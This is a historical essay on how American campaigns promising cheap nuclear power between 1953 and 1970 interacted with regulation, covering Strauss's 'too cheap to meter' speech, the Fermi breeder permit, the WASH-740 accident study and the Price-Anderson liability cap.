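# What past state and industry campaigns promising technological abundance did to public oversight

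## Promises of abundance and the oversight they can affect

Governments and industries have often told the public that a new technology would make some good plentiful, or so cheap that nobody would bother to measure its use. Nuclear electricity is the best-documented case. American officials and companies promoted it from the early 1950s, and the surviving archives, hearing transcripts, lawsuits and trade magazines let historians compare what people said in public with what they wrote to each other. How these promises affected regulation is a separate question from whether they came true. Legislators who expect almost free power may write looser safety laws, and a public that expects it may ask fewer questions. It is also possible that the promises changed nothing and the loose rules had other causes. AI companies now make promises on a similar scale, so the older cases have some relevance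 today.

An abundance campaign is a coordinated effort by a government or industry to persuade the public that a technology will make some good plentiful or nearly free. Coordination is the hard part to prove, because it requires evidence such as budgets, memos or shared scripts, and a speech by one enthusiast is not enough.

Public oversight is the means by which people outside a project can learn its risks, contest it, set conditions on it and obtain redress. It works through regulators, legislatures, courts, the press and independent experts, and some of these can function when others do not. From 1946 to 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons and reactors, kept most of its activities secret, but the law required it to keep a committee of eighteen members of Congress "fully and currently informed". Legislators on that committee could therefore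 learn much more about the hazards than people living near the plants could. *Controlling the Atom*, the official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, describes the arrangement.

Forecasts, advertisements and research programmes all resemble campaigns, and campaigners borrow from all three. A single company magazine, General Electric Review's *Atomic Power for Peace* (1955), contains several of these. In it Bruce Prentice, a manager in the company's reactor business, predicted that nuclear plants would make up 14 per cent of new US generating plants in 1970 and 65 per cent in 1980, by which time utilities would be adding 20 million kilowatts of reactors a year. He gave the rule behind the numbers: half of new plants would be nuclear once nuclear and conventional power cost the same, and all of them once nuclear power was 10 per cent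 cheaper. He also wrote that a conventional steam station was still cheaper to build and run. The forecast was honest but wrong, and anyone could check it against the construction record, which shows that utilities were adding far less than he predicted by 1980.

A few pages earlier the company advertised research reactors, with their power ratings, to universities and firms. Such an advertisement addresses buyers, who can compare prices, refuse, and sue if the product does not work. In his closing lines, Prentice instead promised a prosperity that would make present living standards "pale", and readers had no such remedy if it never came. A research programme has managers who want to learn whether something works. The AEC's plan of late 1948, for example, consisted of five reactors, including one to test materials, one to drive a submarine and two to breed new fuel. A campaigner may quote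 the results of such a programme, or a sober forecast, but is still campaigning if the aim is to win the audience's support or patience for a whole enterprise, on terms that nobody has written down.

### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, a Wall Street banker whom President Eisenhower made chairman of the AEC in 1953, made the best-known promise of this kind in a speech to the National Association of Science Writers in New York on 16 September 1954: "Our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter." *Too Cheap to Meter*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history by agency historian Thomas Wellock, reprints the passage. Strauss began with what scientists had achieved in fifteen years. He said they had turned one element into another, produced unlimited power, used radioactive tracers to study living cells, and come close to the secret of photosynthesis. Along with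 cheap electricity, he said, people could reasonably expect their children to know of great regional famines only as history and to travel over the seas, under them and through the air at great speed and with little danger. They would also live far longer, as medicine overcame disease and explained ageing. He called this the forecast for an age of peace.

Strauss did not say what would generate the electricity, and the nuclear industry later made use of that omission. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, published the fullest case that he had meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and not fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei on which every commercial reactor relies. Strauss championed the AEC's fusion programme, Project Sherwood, but could not have named it in a speech because it was secret. The Forum cited his son, former AEC staff and a biographer. In 2003 Donald Hintz,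 chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, made the same argument to an industry conference.

Strauss almost certainly meant fission when he spoke of power "too cheap to meter". Wellock found no support in Strauss's papers for the claim that he meant fusion. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the civilian reactor programme, and the speech dealt with fission. The best evidence comes from several days later, when reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for reactors. He did not correct them. He said he expected his children and grandchildren to have power too cheap to meter, just as people already had water, and he thought the day might be "close at hand". Secrecy may still have bound him then, but in August 1955, after he had revealed the fusion programme and could speak hopefully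 about it, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect and stressed the "very".

Strauss was less clearly speaking for the government. He told the science writers that a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions, and that he would venture a few "as a person". Newspapers mostly ignored the distinction. The *New York Times* ran the story the next day under the headline "Abundant Power From Atom Seen" (Todayinsci, *Lewis Strauss Quotations*), and its science reporter William Laurence kept repeating Strauss's phrase in articles and a book. There is little sign that the promise was planned. In *National Association of Science Writers Address*, a memo to Strauss, the congressional committee's staff director, Allardice (1954), proposed using the occasion to answer hostile columnists and to tell the public about radioactive fallout from the largest bombs. Cheap power does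 not appear in the memo. This evidence suggests that the most quoted promise of abundance was Strauss's own flourish, and that it became news because of his office. Eisenhower had signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened reactors to private companies, seventeen days earlier, so the promise came too late to shape it.

People in the electricity business disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, a utility, called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, free fuel cuts the bill by only a fifth, since the customer still pays for the plant, the wires and the staff. The trade journal *Electrical World* called the phrase a "delusion" that would make it harder for utilities to explain their costs. Two years earlier, Physics Today's *Commercial Atomic Power* (1952) had already reported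 an industry spokesman's view that cost would hold back large commercial investment for some time.

Strauss was more careful when he talked about actual reactors. In *Informal Talk as Delivered Yesterday*, a speech to the National Press Club four months after the famous one, Strauss (1955) hoped for at least one new reactor a year for several years to bring the cost of nuclear power "down to a competitive basis" with ordinary fuels, which was a much smaller promise than free power. By June 1956, according to the Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*, he was calling an all-out programme of reactor building foolish because the United States already had plenty of conventional power.

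Nobody could have proved Strauss wrong in 1960 or 1980, because his sentence contains nothing to check. It gives no price and no date beyond the lifetime of "our children", and even the word "meter" is ambiguous. A utility might stop metering because power costs next to nothing, or because nearly all its costs are fixed and a flat monthly charge is simpler, and that charge could be high. His comparison with water fits either reading, since a household without a water meter still pays for water. Nor does the sentence name a power source, which is why the industry could argue twenty-six years later that he had been talking about a machine that nobody had yet built. Prentice's forecast gave a date, a price and a power source, so it could be proved wrong. A legislator who grants easy terms in return for a dated promise can reopen them when the date passes, but a promise like Strauss's sets no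 date for doing so.

### How a promise could change oversight

Scholars have described several ways a coordinated promise could weaken oversight if it reaches the public and the people who write the rules. Each should leave different evidence.

Sociologists of expectations study how statements about the future change what people do now. Harro van Lente, whose 1993 thesis *Promising Technology* is an early landmark of the field, described a cycle in which promises become requirements. Once funders and officials accept a promise and put it on their agendas, they have to deliver it and rivals have to match it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays about artificial general intelligence, summarises the related finding that a promise brings in investment, talent and legitimacy, which make its fulfilment more likely. None of this requires anyone to lie, although, as *What Is an Emerging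 Technology?* (2015) points out, people who understand how it works have a reason to raise expectations in order to win funds. This makes oversight harder, because a safety official who asks for a delay is holding up something that superiors have staked their reputations on.

If that is how things went, money and staff should have arrived before the technology proved itself, and officials should have cited dates in official plans when they shortened or waived a review. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), disappointment often follows a period of rising expectations. If the theory is right, officials should respond by defending the schedule first and revising the promise late. The early American programme fits in part. The AEC paid for the country's first full-scale civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, because the project cost more than private companies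 would commit, and Strauss was soon telling journalists that it should be delivering power by 1957. A date does no harm by itself, however, so the theory needs evidence that an inspector gave way to one.

Political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made nuclear power a leading example of a policy monopoly in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In a policy monopoly, a small group of officials and firms controls a policy field, and a favourable public image of the subject sustains that control. If most people associate reactors with progress, and the details are technical, leaving the matter to experts seems natural, and other committees, state governments and courts see no reason to claim a share of control. The congressional committee on atomic energy had the formal power for such a monopoly, as the only joint committee that could receive bills and recommend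 them to Congress. When it held hearings on private reactors in 1953, more than fifty people from forty-six companies, organisations and agencies testified, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history reports that all of them seemed to agree on the importance of atomic power to the future economy.

The theory predicts such agreement, but a technology of real promise would produce it too. The theory's prediction about how a monopoly ends is a better test. Rules should change little for years while the technology's image stays good. When coverage turns negative, outsiders should gain influence through new committees and courts, and the rules should tighten abruptly. Researchers can test this sequence by counting newspaper articles and congressional hearings.

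Regulatory capture is a regulator's steady tendency to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, treats regulation as something an industry buys. Firms offer politicians votes and money to get subsidies, barriers against newcomers and curbs on substitutes. A few firms with a great deal at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little, so the firms usually win. This kind of capture does not require a promise of abundance. If it explains lax oversight, the rules should favour established firms in ways that can be measured in money, and politicians should receive favours in return, whatever the public believes about the technology.

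Later writers added a version of capture in which belief matters. James Kwak, a legal scholar writing about financial regulators in 2014, described "cultural capture", in which officials come to share an industry's outlook because they see its people as their own kind, admire them, or spend their days with them. A grand promise would help here by giving officials a cause to believe in. We would then expect them to use the industry's phrases and cost estimates and dismiss outside critics as ignorant, even where no money or future job is at stake. But a regulator may also agree with an industry because the industry is right. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book in which Kwak's essay appeared, therefore set a demanding standard. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and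 show that the industry acted to bring about the change. The 1954 Act made both kinds of capture easier by giving the AEC a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote reactors and to regulate their safety, but the mandate alone does not show that capture occurred.

The last of these theories, now called the Collingridge dilemma, concerns timing. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, control is inexpensive because few people depend on the technology and engineers can still change it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favoring choices that society can reverse at low cost if they prove to be mistakes.

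A promise of abundance makes the dilemma worse because it gives legislators a reason to hold back while control is still easy, and it speeds the building that makes control difficult. If so, proposals for early rules should fail, with the expected benefits as the stated reason, and officials should later cite the money already spent when they resist changes. Parts of the 1954 law appear to fit this pattern. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, the record of the Act contains little discussion of the dangers to health and safety and little attempt to define them. Congress left the standards to the AEC so that the law would stay flexible. Reactor design fits the theory less well. Pressurised water reactors, which use ordinary water under high pressure to carry off heat, gained a lead over competing types largely because the navy had already developed one for submarines.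 The design did become entrenched early, but a weapons programme had more to do with it than any promise to householders.

### Explanations that need no promise

Military secrecy alone could explain much of the weak oversight. The AEC existed first to make bombs, and the 1946 law closed most of its work to outsiders to guard military secrets. If secrecy is the cause, one would expect restrictions to follow the military sensitivity of the information and ease as the government declassifies it, and civilian technologies with no military side to be open from the beginning. Some episodes don't fit this explanation well. Allardice's memo, written after technical advice on what the Soviet Union already knew, concluded that silence about fallout brought no advantage and that the public badly needed reliable information. The next year the physicist Ralph Lapp published an article on fallout. A senator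 on the congressional committee had the AEC investigate him for revealing secrets, and it eventually cleared him, according to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4*. Secrecy rules can protect an agency from embarrassment as well as a country from its enemies, and outsiders have trouble telling the two uses apart.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union also mattered, apart from secrecy. The United States had enough coal, oil and gas for a generation, and the official history concludes that forecasts of energy demand were hardly enough to make reactors urgent. International prestige was a stronger motive. Gordon Dean, Strauss's predecessor at the AEC, told the 1953 hearings that losing the lead in nuclear power would be a major setback to the country's position in the world. If prestige was the main motive, we would expect officials to have pressed hardest for reactors when a rival announced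 one, and promises of cheap power at home to have made little difference.

Economic interest is an even simpler explanation for the concessions firms won. Time's *Atomic Age New Phase* reports that Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner and firm believer in free enterprise, spent years finding out whether companies would build reactors themselves. He concluded that many wanted to take part, but all wanted the government to pay in one way or another. Firms in that position will lobby for money and easy terms whether or not the public expects free electricity. One way to separate the effect of economic interest from that of promises is to compare the concessions firms won without publicity with those that came with speeches. If the two were equally generous, the speeches had little effect.

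The technology may also have deserved light rules. If reactors were safe and useful, a legislature that left the details to engineers made a sound decision, and calling that weak oversight assumes that stricter rules were needed. The test is whether experts with no stake in the industry agreed at the time, and whether the later record of accidents and costs supported their judgement. The congressional reports on the 1954 Act declared it evident that wider participation in nuclear power need not endanger the public. That may well have been a fair judgement, but the legislators reached it without much inquiry, so it differs from a decision for light rules made after close study of the hazards. Industry did not ask to be free of rules, either. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic business, told Congress that atomic energy would inevitably be among the most heavily regulated American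 industries, and that this need not hold it back so long as the rules were clear.

Several of these causes could work at once, and in any one country and decade, most of them would each leave decisions to a small circle of officials and firms with little outside challenge. Telling the causes apart requires cases where some were present and others absent, such as a promise of abundance that involved no military secrets, or the same reactor under a different regulator.

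Promises can also draw scrutiny. When someone claims that a technology will transform ordinary life, reporters, legislators and opponents have a reason to pay attention and a standard to judge it by. Congress set up its atomic energy committee in 1946 partly because its members understood how much power they were giving the new agency. If promises tend to provoke oversight, hearings, critical articles and demands for disclosure should multiply soon after the boldest claims, especially specific ones. Strauss's sentence was not specific, but the utilities criticized it first, and opponents of nuclear power then did so for decades. Hintz complained in 2003 that the industry had been "plagued" by it since the early days.

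## The American nuclear programme in the official record, 1953 to 1965

Strauss seems to have improvised his line about power too cheap to meter. The Eisenhower administration planned much of its other nuclear publicity in writing, and enough of the documents survive to show what the planners wanted. They began in 1953 with Operation Candor, a campaign about nuclear danger.

A panel of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, wanted officials to be frank about nuclear weapons. It warned that the Soviet Union would probably one day have enough bombs to destroy American civilisation, however many the United States had, and that the public had not taken this in. The panel favoured frankness partly because it would win support for higher taxes and leave the government free to change its policies quickly. Ira Chernus's *Candor And Korea*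 quotes the panel's report and the White House correspondence that followed. A committee of the National Security Council, the president's forum for defence and foreign policy, agreed with the panel. It also wanted information programmes to present the atomic bomb as different only in degree from other weapons.

The Council gave the work to C. D. Jackson, a presidential aide. James Lambie, who headed the project, told the White House chief of staff, Sherman Adams, that candour was only a tool and that the operation was mainly meant to inspire. Adams called it "fiber-toughening for the long pull". By 22 July 1953 the staff had a plan, which the Eisenhower Foundation's *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat* summarises. It proposed six fifteen-minute radio and television programmes with the president and senior officials, and an accompanying national advertising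 campaign. The subjects, which did not include cheap electricity, were communism, Soviet strength, America's alliances and the duties of citizens, who were to buy savings bonds, give blood and support civil defence.

According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), Eisenhower found the drafts of his Atoms for Peace address too gloomy and decided to pair the horror of nuclear war with the benefits of the peaceful atom. In the speech, which he gave to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, he proposed an international agency to which the nuclear powers would give fissionable material for peaceful use. He said that one special purpose would be to provide "abundant electrical energy in the power-starved areas of the world". In private he acknowledged that the scheme would favour the United States, which had the larger stockpile. Mazuzan and Walker call the speech partly propaganda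 and partly an expression of a sincere wish to put the technology to good use, and the documents seem to support both descriptions.

The US Information Agency, which Eisenhower had set up in August 1953 to run publicity abroad, sent travelling exhibitions, films and pamphlets about the peaceful uses of atomic energy to Europe, Latin America and Asia, including Japan. At the United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955, American scientists showed visitors a small working reactor. Experts also presented papers at the conference on the difficulty of insuring reactors.

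This coordinated campaign promised abundance, but its planners wanted Americans to accept a long and expensive Cold War and foreign governments to see the United States as generous. Nothing in the planning papers that Chernus quotes concerns reactor safety or how strictly to regulate private companies. If the campaign loosened the rules, it did so indirectly, by giving legislators a reason to hurry.

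### The dual mandate and the single committee

Two months after the speech, Eisenhower asked Congress to end the government's monopoly on reactors. He argued that private industry would make the fastest progress at the least public cost, and he recommended that the AEC set "minimum" safety and security regulations. Congress largely agreed in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1954, which required the AEC to encourage wide participation in the peaceful uses of atomic energy, license the companies that took part, and protect the public's health and safety from their activities.

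Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the one congressional committee in charge of the field, had considered giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies. Mazuzan and Walker explain that the country had few reactor specialists, and that two agencies would have competed for them and might have worked against each other while the technology was young. These arguments are reasonable, and none depends on a promise of cheap power. Still, the drafting was rather casual. The committee's counsel, George Norris, took the licensing clauses almost word for word from the Federal Communications Act of 1934, which governed radio and telephones.

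One small office in the Atomic Energy Commission, the Division of Civilian Application under the lawyer Harold Price, both processed licences and helped companies enter the nuclear business. Its reactor hazards staff started with an engineer, a physicist and two secretaries, and grew to fourteen professionals within a year. When the general manager proposed the hazards group in 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby asked whether the agency could make the change without affecting reactor development.

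The AEC was careful about some things. Since 1947 it had sent reactor plans to a committee of outside scientists, whose first chairman, the physicist Edward Teller, recalled that friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The committee asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and guard against it, then tried to think of something worse. The agency adopted an independent scientific body's limits on radiation doses, allowed the public a tenth of the workers' dose, and tightened its rules after that body tightened its limits. A dual mandate need not produce weak standards where outside experts have already agreed on a number. Reactor design had no such number, so the AEC had to use its own judgement.

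Congress provided little independent check on the AEC. The 1954 Act required the Joint Committee to hold yearly hearings on the industry's progress, and at the first, early in 1955, its members repeatedly urged the AEC to keep its licensing rules simple and process applications quickly. They were as eager for reactors as the agency they oversaw. This is close to what Baumgartner and Jones mean by a policy monopoly. It began to weaken in 1956, and insiders were the first to dissent.

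### The Fermi reactor

Walker Cisler, president of the Detroit Edison electric company, was one of the industry's keenest advocates of nuclear power. He headed the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium that proposed a 100-megawatt plant at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie, and named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Detroit was 29 miles to the north and Toledo 30 miles to the south.

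The reactor was a fast breeder. Most reactors use water or another material to slow down neutrons, the particles that split uranium nuclei, because slow neutrons split them more readily. A fast breeder does not slow them down. Some of the neutrons split the fuel, and spare ones turn a surrounding blanket of ordinary uranium into plutonium, so the reactor makes at least as much fuel as it uses. This made breeders attractive to a country short of uranium, and they came closer than any other design on offer to giving promises of abundance a technical basis. The heat is carried off by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

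In November 1955 the AEC's small breeder reactor in Idaho, EBR-I, partly melted during an experiment. Researchers were studying the tendency of its chain reaction to speed up, under some conditions, as the core got hotter. In a stable reactor it should slow down. They raised the power, cut the flow of coolant and planned to stop the reaction quickly, but an operator misunderstood an order and used the slower controls. The incident took about two seconds. Analysts later concluded that heat had bowed the fuel rods.

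Cisler's company applied for a construction permit in January 1956. On 6 June the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's group, told the AEC's general manager that there was too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The committee said it was "impossible to say" whether experiments could supply the information by the time the company wanted to start. It asked for proof that the Idaho fault could not occur in the new design, for tests of whether molten fuel could collect and restart the chain reaction, and for faster work on a larger test breeder, which the AEC did not expect to run before 1959.

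Harvey Brooks, a Harvard engineer who led the subcommittee on the project, was one of the optimists and thought the experiments would probably settle the known questions. He worried about the lack of a prototype, because in his experience new technologies always surprised their designers, often in apparently trivial details, and planned tests could not cover problems nobody had anticipated.

Cisler had by then chosen 8 August for the ground-breaking and invited Strauss. On 28 June Strauss mentioned this to a House appropriations subcommittee as evidence that private industry was making progress. He was answering the chairman, Clarence Cannon, who supported publicly owned power and complained that the United States was falling behind. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the safety committee's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee. Murray was asking for more research money. He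 was also at odds with Strauss over several things, and without that quarrel the committee's letter might have stayed in the files for years.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked for a copy of the letter. The commissioners sent one on 13 July and asked him to keep it "administratively confidential", but he returned it. They refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. They argued, fairly as a general point, that advisers would stop speaking frankly if the public could read their advice. But Price had already given the letter to the company in mid-June. After the commissioners dealt with this in October, they released the letter and told the Joint Committee that their request for confidentiality had been a mistake. The letter contained no military secrets, so the secrecy rules made for the bomb do not explain why they withheld it.

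The commissioners had meanwhile voted three to one, on 1 August, to grant a permit. Price's staff thought that the problems could be solved during construction. The conditional permit let the company build the plant, but the company would need a second licence to run it. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting for that assurance "might delay a very important program". Murray dissented and asked that the press release mention the divided vote, but his colleagues refused. The AEC's own rules would have let it announce its intention or hold a hearing first, but the staff did not present those options to the commissioners.

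On 31 August three trade unions, among them the United Automobile Workers, asked the AEC for a hearing and for suspension of the permit. They were the first intervenors in the agency's history. Many of their members lived near the site, but the unions also had political motives. They favoured public power, a national election was two months away, and Anderson had personally encouraged the head of the auto workers to act. These motives did not weaken their safety questions, but a partisan fight did help to open the process. The AEC granted the hearing, which began in January 1957, but refused to stop construction. Price warned the agency's outside consultants that they might be prosecuted under the conflict-of-interest laws if they testified for the unions. The AEC did not issue its final decision, in favour of the permit, until May 1959.

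The courts had to decide whether the AEC must find the reactor safe to operate before allowing its construction. The unions argued that it must, because once a company had spent so much money the pressure to let the plant run would be irresistible. In June 1960 a federal appeals court agreed by two to one and ordered construction to stop, but the company won a stay and kept building. On 12 June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven to two. Justice William Brennan held that the 1954 Act allowed the AEC to go step by step and leave the definitive safety finding until the second licence. He also read Congress's failure to change the procedure as approval of it, although Anderson had written to the government's lawyer to object to that reading. Justice William Douglas, in dissent, described the dilemma that Collingridge would write about nearly twenty years later, warning that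 once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe. The reactor started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a piece of zirconium sheet came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Engineers had added the sheet late in the design as a safety measure. The operators shut the reactor down, nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity left the plant. The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed for good in 1972. Supporters of the permit could say that the building had protected the public, as the AEC's staff had predicted. But the cause was a seemingly minor detail that nobody had thought to test, which is what Brooks had worried about.

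### WASH-740 and the liability cap

The companies wanted protection from lawsuits before they would run reactors. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress in 1954 that a bad accident could cause damages exceeding the assets of any contractor or insurer. Insurers formed pools and offered about $60 million of cover for each plant, when the most they had offered any other industry was $15 million. The companies said this was too little. Representative Chet Holifield of California, a Democrat on the Joint Committee, said that the people who had run a great propaganda drive for private nuclear power were now "becoming a little coy" and wanted the government to provide an incentive.

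The AEC's staff proposed that the government cover all damage above the private insurance, arguing that any ceiling would be arbitrary and might leave victims without compensation. Anderson, a former insurance man, thought that budget-minded colleagues would never pass an unlimited commitment. The Joint Committee's staff director, James Ramey, suggested a limit of $500 million because it was halfway between zero and $1 billion. In May 1956 Libby testified that the worst accident at a reactor of 100,000 thermal kilowatts might cause $50 million to $200 million in damage, which made Ramey's figure look ample. The AEC then recalculated for plants of the size companies were building, and the top estimate rose to $900 million, but the committee kept the $500 million limit. The commissioners gave up their own bill because, as Vance told the committee, passing a bill that year mattered more than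 its terms.

The bill failed in 1956 after it became entangled in a fight over government-built reactors, and the delay left time for a proper accident study. Anderson had asked for one in July. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which a group of universities ran for the AEC, delivered it in March 1957, and people came to know it by its document number, WASH-740. The researchers imagined a reactor of 100 to 200 electrical megawatts about thirty miles from a large city. They assumed that it had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full load of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms. They then worked through three accidents:

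| What escapes from the reactor building | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None likely | None likely |
| The gases and iodine, and 1 per cent of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
| Half of all the fission products | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

In the last case, property damage ran from $500,000 to about $7 billion. The wide ranges come mostly from differences in weather and particle size. The study gives no upper limit, because there was no way to calculate one, and adds that extremely bad conditions could do more harm than its worst case.

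WASH-740 had less evidence for the probability of a major accident than for its consequences. Some experts refused to give a number. Others put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, figures that WASH-740 warned had "no demonstrable basis in fact". It nevertheless took the most pessimistic one and assumed 100 running reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident. That gives 100 × 1/100,000 × 3,000, or an average of three deaths a year across the country. For any one American, the risk of death comes to roughly one in 50 million a year, against one in 5,000 for a car accident. The comparison is fair as an average but not much help in setting a liability cap, because a cap matters only in the rare year when an accident happens.

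In that year the Price-Anderson Act would have provided $560 million, with $500 million from the government and $60 million from insurers. This was 8 per cent of the $7 billion in the worst case. Congress could vote more money afterwards but did not have to. Strauss presented the study to the Joint Committee as evidence that major accidents were very unlikely and that the bill was needed, while Holifield used it to argue against the bill. In the House, Holifield proposed an amendment under which an adverse report from the safety committee would block a licence. The House, which had trouble keeping a quorum, rejected it overwhelmingly, and Eisenhower signed the Act on 2 September 1957.

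The Price-Anderson Act limited what victims could recover after a reactor accident, but it also strengthened public oversight by giving outsiders more chance to object to reactors beforehand. After the Fermi affair, Anderson added clauses that established the safety committee in law, required it to publish its reports, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three clauses but accepted them to get the indemnity. General Electric and the insurance pools supported them, contrary to what one would expect from simple regulatory capture.

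The AEC asked Brookhaven to update the study in 1964, when Congress was due to consider extending the indemnity and companies were ordering much larger reactors. The new worst case was far worse, at up to 45,000 deaths, because a bigger reactor holds more radioactive material and the researchers again assumed that the containment failed. The AEC did not publish it. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that accidents had become less likely but that their consequences could be greater than the 1957 study had estimated. He gave no figures. Congress extended the Act that year and kept the $560 million total. The AEC released the working papers only in 1973, under the threat of a lawsuit. It had some excuse for holding back, since a death toll without a probability can mislead people, but it had published one in 1957. The working papers also show that some staff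 worried about strengthening the public's belief that reactors were unsafe. Protecting the technology's image probably mattered more in this decision than in any other during these years.

### Promises, money and rivalry

In at least one internal AEC discussion, a commissioner explicitly linked expected benefits to light regulation. Early in 1955 Libby told his fellow commissioners that the great hazard was that a benefit to mankind would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Willis Gale, chairman of the Commonwealth Edison power company, made a similar argument about liability to the Joint Committee in 1956. He said that competitive nuclear power would be good for everybody, and asked why everybody should not share the risk through the government. Both men used the prospect of future plenty as a reason for the public to accept less protection. But neither mentioned free electricity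 or the president's campaign, and both may have reached the same view without them.

The industry's financial concerns are enough to explain the liability cap, without any promise of abundance. General Electric's contracts for civilian reactors let it stop work if it did not get liability protection, and in March 1957 McCune told the Joint Committee that the company would stop work on Commonwealth Edison's Dresden plant in Illinois unless Congress acted. Legislators who wanted reactors had little answer to that. Some of the industry's position may have been bargaining. In 1955 Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, said that the lack of insurance would not delay its reactor. A year later, when a government scheme looked likely, it said it would not load the fuel without one.

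Rivalry with the Soviet Union and Britain explains much of the hurry. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee called nuclear power a race in which anything but victory would be "a disastrous defeat", and Strauss made his remark about the ground-breaking in response to Cannon's complaint that the country was falling behind. But the rivalry is hard to separate from the promise of abundant electricity. In October 1953 Murray warned that countries short of power would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the nuclear power race. If he was right, promising abundant electricity was one way the United States competed.

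Military secrecy explains only part of what the AEC withheld after the 1954 Act took effect. The unions had trouble getting classified technical data for their case, but the AEC did not rely on military secrecy to defend its two best-known refusals, over the Fermi letter and the 1965 update.

The archives are poor evidence of how the campaign affected the public. Mazuzan and Walker found that most people in 1956 either supported nuclear power or were indifferent to it, and that no public-interest group was actively opposing it. Official speeches and exhibitions may have produced that mood, or people may have had no reactor nearby to think about. The memos are not enough to determine which explanation is right, or what Congress would have passed if Eisenhower had never given his speech. They also record only what officials were willing to write down or say in a minuted meeting. Mazuzan and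 Walker worked for the AEC's successor, though they had full access to the files and sole control of their conclusions.

The surviving record is also uneven. Historians know so much about the Fermi permit because Murray broke with his fellow commissioners and the unions sued. The AEC had already issued two construction permits by the same closed procedure, for water-cooled reactors its experts understood much better, and nobody objected. The lack of protest may mean that those two decisions were sound, or only that no commissioner made the advisers' letters public.

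## Lawsuits, hearings and the end of the Atomic Energy Commission, 1965 to 1977

The clauses that Senator Anderson added to the law in 1957 guaranteed a public hearing before the AEC allowed anyone to build a reactor, but for years these hearings gave outsiders little chance to change a decision. The AEC's staff and the company settled their differences beforehand, then both supported the application at the hearing. The AEC published the staff's safety evaluation only about twenty days before the hearing, which left intervenors little time to study it. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) adds that the licensing boards refused to consider anything outside the agency's legal remit, such as the hot water a plant would discharge into a river. In 1965 a panel advising the AEC on licensing recommended clearer design rules partly because they would help in "limiting harassment by intervenors".

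The early opponents were mostly people who lived near a proposed site, and some of them won. At Ravenswood in New York City they objected to the number of people living nearby, and at Bodega Bay in California they objected to the risk of earthquakes. Between 1966 and 1968 groups challenged plants in New York, Minnesota, Maryland, Florida and Vermont, but they shared no organisation or aim.

### The surge in orders

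In 1963 General Electric won the contract for a 515-megawatt reactor at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, by offering to build the whole plant for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to start a market. Westinghouse copied the offer, and the two companies sold twelve such plants in three years and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. They had put their promise of cheap power into contracts, so the utilities could hold them to the price. Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, twenty in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of the new capacity they bought.

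The new plants were also much bigger. Operators had experience only with reactors of about 200 megawatts or less, while manufacturers were selling designs of 800 to 1,100 megawatts. By the time Oyster Creek began commercial operation in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for thirty-eight larger plants.

The regulatory staff grew from 339 people in 1964 to 540 in 1971, in an agency of about 7,000. Peter Morris, who ran reactor licensing, said in November 1966 that his staff was already "swamped". The average construction permit review took eighteen months in 1970, up from ten in 1967. Nobody had expected the boom, which partly excuses the staff shortage and the delays. But Walker also found that officials elsewhere in the AEC worried that zealous regulators might interfere with their programmes, and thought it an advantage to keep them few, isolated and overworked. Glenn Seaborg,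 the chairman, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. In a book he co-wrote in 1971, he predicted that nuclear power would soon be "so cheap and so abundant" that it would speed the development of poor countries.

### Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1 January 1970, gave outsiders their best legal tool. It required every federal agency to study the environmental effects of its major decisions and publish a detailed statement on them. The AEC published its final rules for carrying out the Act that December. Under these rules, companies had to submit environmental statements, but the AEC proposed to do little with them.

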